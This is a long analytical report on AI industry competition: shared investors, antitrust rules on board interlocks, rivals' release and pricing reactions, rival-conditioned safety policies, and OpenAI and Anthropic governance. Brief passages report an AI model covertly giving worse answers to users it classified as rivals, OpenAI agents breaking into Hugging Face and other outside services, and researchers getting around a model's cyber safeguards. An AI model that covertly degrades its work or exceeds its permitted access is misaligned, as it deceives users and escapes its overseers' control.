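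Both findings can be true. Companies in the same industry may learn from a shared investor without competing for the same customers, whereas two drugs for the same disease are close substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the competing drug developers, because they sell similar models to the same businesses. If the drug result applied to them, shared investors would withhold money from whichever company fell behind, and the leader would face less competition.

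The best-known study of common ownership concerns large asset managers, not venture capital. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) found that air fares on US routes were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the evidence and found that the link with fares came from the airlines' market shares on each route, which the first study had combined with shareholdings to measure common ownership. Because market shares and fares affect each other, this link is weak evidence about the effect of common owners. The second study also showed that the result depends on how much control shareholders are assumed to keep while an airline is bankrupt.

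Azar and his colleagues have defended their result, but the dispute remains open. Part of their evidence came from the 2009 merger of two asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares on particular routes.

Critics have also asked how a fund with a few per cent of an airline could influence the price of a ticket. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) suggested an answer in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*. They found that in industries where rivals have the same shareholders, executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance. Investors may therefore soften competition by giving managers less reason to compete hard, without asking anyone to raise a price.

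### Why shared investors can do little to restrain AI companies

The investors in the drug study could influence a start-up because young drug companies depend heavily on a few venture firms for advice and their next round of funding. By contrast, Anthropic has about 300 investors and OpenAI about 230. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq invested in Anthropic years before its listing, but each has only a small stake, some as low as 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). If one such fund refused to invest again unless both companies slowed down, other investors would probably take its place while the companies were doing well.

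These investors don't have much voting influence either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The pay mechanism in the airline debate is also unlikely to work at Anthropic, because the founders' shares give them a strong reason to want the company to win, whatever else the other shareholders own.

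Investors can still put pressure on a company in a crisis. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within four days after a revolt by employees and "huge pressure from investors" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But those investors sided with the staff against a board that had tried to use its power. Shared investors who wanted a slowdown would have to oppose a popular chief executive.

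Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have more power to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic than the venture firms do, because they own parts of both companies and supply computing that both need. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and its $50 billion would buy about 5.9% of OpenAI at the spring valuation. But all three also earn money from selling chips and computing, and a faster race increases those sales. They therefore have less reason to restrain the companies than an investor who owns only shares.

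Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes large technology companies' stakes in AI developers as hedges on their own AI work, and suspects that the companies stop short of control only to avoid raising "red flags". Such a hedge can reduce a company's fear of losing. If Google's own models fell behind Claude, its shares in Anthropic would make up for part of the loss. But with that protection, Google can also take bigger risks with its own models.

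A venture firm that holds shares in several rivals has less reason to want one to beat another. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, investors who own equal parts of both teams would have no hostility, and so no reason to accept more danger in order to win. They would still lose both investments in a disaster. The firm's limited partners have even more to lose, because a pension fund that owns shares across the economy would also suffer if an accident hurt other industries. But limited partners would have to influence a chief executive through the venture fund, so their interest in caution may have very little effect.

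### Leaks, softer competition and more money for every racer

People worry about shared investors for different reasons, and some of these worries conflict. An investor who meets the managers of two rival companies could pass secrets between them, deliberately or by accident. As in the race models, a company that learns a rival's secret could speed up or feel reassured, depending on the secret. OpenAI's condition on confidential information makes leaks of either kind less likely. Investors with small stakes and no board seat may also have little confidential information to pass on.

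Weaker competition would be bad for customers, who could pay more and wait longer for better models. People who think the companies are moving dangerously fast might welcome the delay, but shared owners would slow the companies only as far as doing so raised the value of their shares. They would have no financial reason to consider harm to others that didn't affect their portfolios, and they might accept higher prices without any slowdown in research.

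The worry that common ownership puts more money into the race has the strongest support, because it doesn't require investors to influence company decisions. The old norm would have required OpenAI's backers to leave Anthropic and xAI to others, but without that norm the same firm can fund all three. The model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn suggests that this makes a crowded race both faster and more dangerous.

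The size of this effect is uncertain. If the norm had held, firms that had never backed OpenAI might have given Anthropic the same money, perhaps at a lower price. Anthropic also had money from Amazon and Google, so it did not depend only on venture firms willing to break the norm. The norm would probably have mattered most to a new developer with no technology company backing it.

### US law on shared directors

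American law lets a fund own small stakes in two rivals but restricts who may sit on their boards. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, forbids one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, and a violation does not require proof of harm. The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) explains that the rule is meant to prevent rivals from coordinating decisions or exchanging sensitive information. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed the statement in Musk's case against OpenAI without taking a side on the facts.

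The agencies argued that a firm can break the rule by sending different people to the two boards if both act as its agents. The venture firm Spark Capital has a partner on Anthropic's board, so on this reading it could not appoint another to OpenAI's. They also argued that a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote, can count as a director in some circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) described the statement as a sign that companies should expect closer scrutiny.

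Small companies are exempt. In 2025 the rule applied only if each corporation had more than about $51 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, and at least about $5 million in competing sales, according to the law firm BCLP. Frontier developers are far above these limits. The exemption for competing sales that are less than 2% of either corporation's total sales could matter more to them. A technology company with $500 billion in yearly sales could sell almost $10 billion of competing AI products and still share a director with an AI developer.

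Musk's side complained about two people with ties to both OpenAI and Microsoft. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023 while he was a Microsoft director. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, was an observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim because both had left before Musk's side raised it, so it never decided whether the arrangements were legal. The agencies had warned that a resignation doesn't necessarily end the problem, since a company may still have sensitive information it got through a shared director.

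A shared investor who tried to slow both companies down could also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the agencies' statement, this can include an agreement organised by an outsider. In one case, Apple arranged a price-fixing agreement among book publishers, although it did not compete with them. An investor who got OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on a slower pace might break the law in the same way, even if its aim was safety. Talking to each company separately would be less risky, but courts can infer a tacit agreement from what companies do.

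## How the companies have responded to one another's moves

Shared investors can do little to restrain the frontier developers, so the pace depends mostly on how the companies react to one another. In some of the race models, a company changes speed when its rival does, and players in the race game often copied a rival's last choice. The dated record of real companies' releases, prices, hires and safety policies contains some evidence of the same behaviour. Two moves can be close together by coincidence, so the interval between them and any stated motive help to judge whether one was a response to the other.

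### Releases, prices and share sales

OpenAI released ChatGPT in response to a competitor, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks is too short to train a large model, so OpenAI must have built the product around one it already had. Even so, ChatGPT's success drew other companies and investors into the field. Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business (Goldman, 2025).

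Three years later the positions had reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after its previous model.

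OpenAI denied that the release was a reply to Google, though it looks like one. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week. Customers such as Shopify and Zoom had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had finished it before the memo. Simo had a reason to say this, because customers might distrust a rushed model, but the testers could have contradicted her if it were false.

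The code red changed how OpenAI used its staff and computing power. Reacting this way speeds up one product by delaying others, so a company's overall rate of progress may hardly change. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

In September 2026, five developers released models within three days:

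| Date | Releases |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 2 September | Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and K2 Horizon, from a university in Abu Dhabi |

Altman told CNBC that all the companies were releasing updates faster, partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays. 凤凰网's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese digest of the CNBC report, also quotes Ahmed Abbasi of the University of Notre Dame, who pointed to competition. He said developers want a share of customers' budgets and keep reminding customers that they innovate at least as fast as anyone else. Both explanations may be right, since holidays can affect which week a company releases an update, while rivalry can affect how many updates it releases in a year.

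Prices are better evidence of a reaction, because a company can change them in a day. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6 Astra* that these are exactly Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. OpenAI evidently knew its rival's prices and chose to match rather than undercut them. xAI cut its prices in the spring by roughly 40% for input and 60% for output between two versions of Grok, according to alckasoc (2026) in *April 2026 Frontier Model Wave Review*.

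The next cluster of releases began on 28 October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), by the end of that weekend a user's bill had revealed that OpenAI was quietly testing GPT-6.2 Astra on customers, and people had found the name of an unreleased Claude model in code Anthropic had published. OpenAI's model was already in use within days of Google's release, so OpenAI can't have built it in reply and could at most have chosen the release date with Google in mind.

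OpenAI and Anthropic also competed for investors' attention as they prepared to go public. In May 2026 many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. A filing takes much longer than a week to prepare, so OpenAI must have started preparing before Anthropic's announcement. BNN Bloomberg reports that each company saw an early listing as a way to influence how investors would value both of them. Executives pressed their bankers for news of the other company's plans, and some banks set up internal barriers to prevent leaks. OpenAI later postponed its listing.

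### How long a lead lasts

Public rankings suggest that most recent leads have been short, and a company gains little by taking risks to win a lead that disappears within weeks. In late 2025, Gemini 3 set off a run of releases in which Claude Opus 4.5 regained first place on some coding tests and GPT-5.2 then made further gains on reasoning, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). All three models appeared within a few weeks of each other. Kahn reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time on OpenAI's own test of professional work, compared with 59.6% for Claude and 53.3% for Gemini.

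The lead held by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also brief. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, twelve days after Google's model reached first place, and Artificial Analysis (November 2026) then ranked Anthropic's model first. In Gan's model of the industry, a one-year lead raises a company's chance of winning the prize from about 33% to 55%, but a twelve-day lead raises it only to about 34%.

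Which company leads also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November, based on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. But it found the model weak at software engineering, so a customer who wanted software might reasonably have chosen another.

Google's experience suggests that a company can fall behind and recover. In September, it had no model that matched Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* described users who doubted that a stronger Gemini would ever appear. Google was back in first place eight weeks later. But Google has large profits and its own chips. A company that depends on investors might have lost their support in the meantime.

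Some leads last longer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that experts had missed for nearly two decades. On 7 August, four months later, OpenAI said for the first time that one of its models might have critical cyber capabilities. The comparison is rough, because the companies used different tests and OpenAI's models may have had comparable skills earlier without the company recognising them. Public rankings also omit unreleased models, so the gap between two companies may be larger or smaller than the rankings suggest.

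A commercial lead can last longer than a technical one because customers who have built their software around one model may not switch every few weeks. Even so, by some measures, OpenAI lost its early lead in coding tools to Anthropic among business customers.

Short leads give companies less reason to race for first place, but they still have reason to keep up. A company that stops for a year while five others continue will probably be last, even if none of the others stays first for long. The pattern of short leads could end abruptly if AI systems take over most AI research and the first company to reach that point pulls away. So far in 2026, AI has done a growing share of that research, but the company in first place has kept changing.

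### Hiring, acquisitions and free models

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up by recruiting its rivals' researchers. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* says Mark Zuckerberg reportedly offered pay packages worth up to $300 million. A successful offer helps Meta and weakens the researcher's former employer. Offers that large also raise what every rival must pay to keep its staff, which increases its need for investors' money. Yet when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* still described the company as playing catch-up.

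SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. By early December 2026 it had renamed the tool Grok Build (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...*, December 2026). The purchase gives xAI direct access to programmers, among whom Anthropic has done especially well. Without a statement of motive, the purchase is weak evidence of a reaction to Anthropic or any other particular rival, though a response to Anthropic would make sense. Companies negotiate acquisitions over months and make them for several reasons.

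A company can also hurt a rival's business by giving a model away. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Suppose a developer charges $10 for answers that cost $3 to produce and spends the difference on training. If someone publishes an equally good model, hosting companies can sell answers of the same quality for little more than $3, and the developer must cut its price or lose customers. A publisher that earns its money elsewhere can afford to give models away. Nvidia, which recently began publishing its own models, may even sell more chips when models are cheap.

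Open models were putting pressure on prices by spring 2026. alckasoc found that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax matched the best closed models on coding tasks at about a third of the cost, although the closed models still led on the hardest reasoning tests. The Chinese companies may not have meant to damage OpenAI or Anthropic, since a company with few foreign customers may publish a model simply to get people to use it. Lower prices make a lead less valuable but also push companies that sell access to keep improving their models, so the effect on the race is uncertain.

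Anthropic tried to hinder its rivals more directly. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a 319-page document about the model mentioned a hidden safeguard. If Fable classified someone's work as developing a competing frontier model, it would give them worse answers without notice. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's share sale, reports that researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. Anthropic argues that careful companies must stay in front, which also gives it a reason to slow down the others.

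### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Two developers have said in writing that their safety measures may depend on what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, covers the case in which a rival releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own safeguards against the same danger, on three conditions:

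- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it publishes information to support this.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the whole document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions, because its internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards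 are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company required stronger safeguards for stronger models and wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes.

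Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the company's position by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stopped, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in an accompanying post that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to call them safe but did not prove them dangerous. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

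Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described one of the required security standards as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the pledge by defining the requirements loosely, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

The defence is a reasonable account of what one company can achieve. But by the new policy's own account, the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

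In place of a general promise to pause, Anthropic made narrower ones that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
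| Strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to match careful competitors resembles the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each company paces as long as the other does. This promise will rarely apply while companies know so little about one another's safety work. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead could also be weak in practice, because a lead of a few weeks leaves room for only a short delay.

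People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he preferred an open change to a silent breach. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change, writing that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. A critic who replied to another copy of the essay wrote that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

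Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the first policy and $380 billion in the month it removed the pause, when it also raised $30 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* connects the change to investors, arguing that those who pay such prices expect growth that a pause would interrupt. However, Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout this period, so any later change of policy would have coincided with a higher valuation. Over the same period, the rating group SaferAI lowered its score for the company's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9, and then to 1.7. Investors still paid more, which suggests that they tolerated weaker commitments but not that they demanded them.

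Anthropic's first policy also allowed it to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Anthropic therefore had an escape clause a year and a half before OpenAI published its own, and could not have copied it from OpenAI. Williams and Freund analysed the 2026 change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, they accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning but warned that the many companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken theirs too.

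### Models held back and training paused

Companies have also delayed releases when their rivals had not. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model for the second time that summer, saying OpenAI needed more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Caution makes particular sense with such models because a developer can't recall one after publishing it.

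In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the general public and gave access to selected organisations, about 200 by June, so that they could repair their systems. OpenAI's first visible response came that same month, when it offered security workers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer of their requests, according to TheWhiteBox's *12 insights to keep you abreast with AI*. In September, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, which Semafor compared with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but it planned to open the model to all paying users within days.

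OpenAI's largest act of restraint followed the incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside services:

- July: OpenAI stops its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restores some of this work under tighter controls. Over the following weeks it also pauses reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intends to release.
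- 7 August: It says it cannot rule out that Astra, a model in development, has critical cyber capabilities.
- 18 August: It announces the two-week pause and says that its largest planned training run of this kind is still on hold.
- 1 September: It concludes that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
- 3 September: It releases Astra with additional safeguards.

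*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as OpenAI's first in any part of its development for safety reasons. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, but the pause was still costly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

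OpenAI's accounts of its motive differ slightly. Altman said that the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios, but OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its written explanation, OpenAI cites both the break-in and Astra's abilities. Its framework also required safeguards during the development of any model with critical capabilities. The company is now rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version should show whether OpenAI tightens or loosens a rule that has just slowed it down.

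No rival announced a matching pause that summer. Google released three of its cheaper Flash models in six weeks, the last on 2 September, according to Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, yet Astra scored higher than Claude Fable on most of the tests OpenAI published. OpenAI stayed near the front despite its short pause, which fits the evidence that the lead changes quickly. Anthropic delayed a training run in November, but this was three months later and it gave its own reasons, so it was not clearly following OpenAI.

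Researchers at Amazon found a way around the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the White House. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone for nineteen days, as codingwithroby recounts. Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, had put its concern about the model, or its own interests as a competitor, ahead of Anthropic's sales.

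Rivals have also copied safety practices. Anthropic credits its 2023 safety policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies also adopted filters similar to Anthropic's, which block requests for help with biological weapons. This is the best evidence for a "race to the top", but Anthropic is judging its own influence. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs anyway.

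### How to tell a reaction from a coincidence

Journalists report a company's quick response to a rival more often than they report the lack of one, so a list of known episodes makes companies look more reactive than they are. Frequent releases also produce coincidences. Suppose five developers each release a model every six weeks, on unrelated dates. After any release, each of the four rivals has a 5/6 chance of releasing nothing in the following week, so the chance that all four release nothing is (5/6)⁴, or 48%. In the other 52% of cases, at least one rival releases a model within a week by coincidence.

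Outside events can also lead companies to release models at about the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both became available on 9 July 2026, nine days after the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. Platformer observed that the main question about a new model at the time was whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. Two companies waiting for the same officials may release models together without responding to each other.

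Companies' statements about their motives help explain their moves, but companies choose these statements with care. To protect its reputation, a developer may deny that it rushed a model, and it may blame rivals when it weakens a safety policy. Reuters' four sources on ChatGPT described events from more than three years earlier, and readers can't tell whether any of them gained from the story.

To test whether companies react to one another, researchers could compare what each company did after a rival's move with the internal schedule it had set beforehand. If Google released a strong model unexpectedly, they could check whether OpenAI brought its own release forward, shortened its safety tests or shifted computing between projects. They would compare these changes with those in ordinary weeks, and count the cases in which OpenAI did nothing. The suspension of Fable 5 would be a useful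 case, because Anthropic's rivals had not planned for it and it removed a strong competitor for nineteen days. If fear of falling behind shortens safety tests, OpenAI and Google should have tested for longer during that period. But the same government was also reviewing other companies' models, so researchers would have to separate the effect of those reviews from that of weaker competition.

To detect investors' influence, the test would need to compare OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend more on outside money, with Google and Meta. If investors add to the pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic should react more strongly to a rival's release, especially in the months before they sell shares. OpenAI's haste to file in June 2026 fits that prediction, but Google declared a code red over ChatGPT when it didn't need to raise money. The schedules and test records are confidential, so only the companies,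 or evaluators with an employee's access, could make the comparison.

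## Who can overrule whom inside the companies

In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive decides when to train or release a product. An insider who wants a slower pace has to persuade or overrule someone in this chain. The leading US developers have all changed this arrangement, usually to give founders or a body with a public purpose more power than their shares alone would.

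### How OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and lost

Until October 2025, the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and investors elected none of them. OpenAI advised investors, in its terms, to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news minutes before the public did. Three groups then put pressure on the directors:

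- More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, signed it too.
- Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. It also supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology.
- The venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees stood to lose money. Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some considered suing.

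According to press reports, the directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had removed him left.

Nobody had the legal power to overturn the board's decision. The directors reversed it because OpenAI was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find new jobs separately and would have lost access to the chips they used. Investors helped reverse the decision even though they had no vote.

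The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board tried to slow development. A law firm hired by OpenAI reviewed the dismissal and found that it followed a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. At the time, the directors explained the dismissal so briefly that employees had little reason to take their side. A board that named a specific danger might have kept more support.

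### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and it keeps that right even when new share sales reduce its stake. If it bought no shares in the spring 2026 round, its stake fell to about 22%.

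The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI restructure. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require OpenAI to take precautions, including halting the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. An attorney general can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

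The main weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members when the arrangement began. A director who had approved a launch for the company could then review that decision for the foundation. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was an exception because he sat only on the foundation's board. The attorneys general also required that, within a year, a second foundation director have no seat on the company's board.

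No publicly known dispute has tested whether the committee can overrule Altman. One of the pressures of 2023 has also grown, because employees' shares are worth far more now than they were at the company's $86 billion valuation.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh the shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

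Directors have wide freedom in how they strike this balance. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a founder with $20 billion of stock can still vote on whether to delay a profitable model.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares in a private company, or either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, in a listed one. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, a 2% holding was worth about $19 billion, so very few could have sued. In November, Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a charity or a group of worried investors could afford. They would still have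 to show that no sensible person could approve the directors' choice. Customers, neighbours and accident victims cannot sue over the balance, though they may have other claims.

The law therefore protects cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones. If Anthropic's directors gave up $10 billion of revenue to test a model for longer, shareholders who sued over the lost revenue would have a weak case. But directors who released the model early could defend themselves just as easily by citing its benefits.

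The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, though it chooses the measures of success. Anthropic has promised to report to the public every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust that elects most of the company's directors.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, according to CNBC. In Delaware, the directors must propose such a change before shareholders vote on it, and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. At Anthropic, the founders could supply that majority by themselves, but directors chosen by the trust could refuse to propose the change.

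### Anthropic's five kinds of share

The version of Anthropic's prospectus dated two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), calls the company's governance structure "novel". It separates ownership from votes, and the general vote from the choice of most directors:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
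| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
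| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share lets them control the general vote, which elects the other three directors and decides ordinary shareholder proposals. Public shareholders can therefore lose every vote even if they own most of the voting stock.

Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, the founders' ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits and the same 50.1% of the vote. A founder may also keep the votes on some donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes two permanent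 agreements under which Dario Amodei votes Anthropic shares held by charities.

If most of the founders can't agree on a question, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. This is the only situation in which ordinary shareholders could decide something. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors would serve three-year terms and only about a third would face election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace the directors whom shareholders elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

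Venture investors lost their last formal power at Anthropic when the company listed. Until then, holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer. The founders' majority now decides all three seats that the trust doesn't fill. Venture firms can still advise the company or sell their shares, but they can't elect a director to press for speed.

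### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and how it can be overridden

The trust is a separate body whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic. It has places for five trustees, and in October 2026 it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

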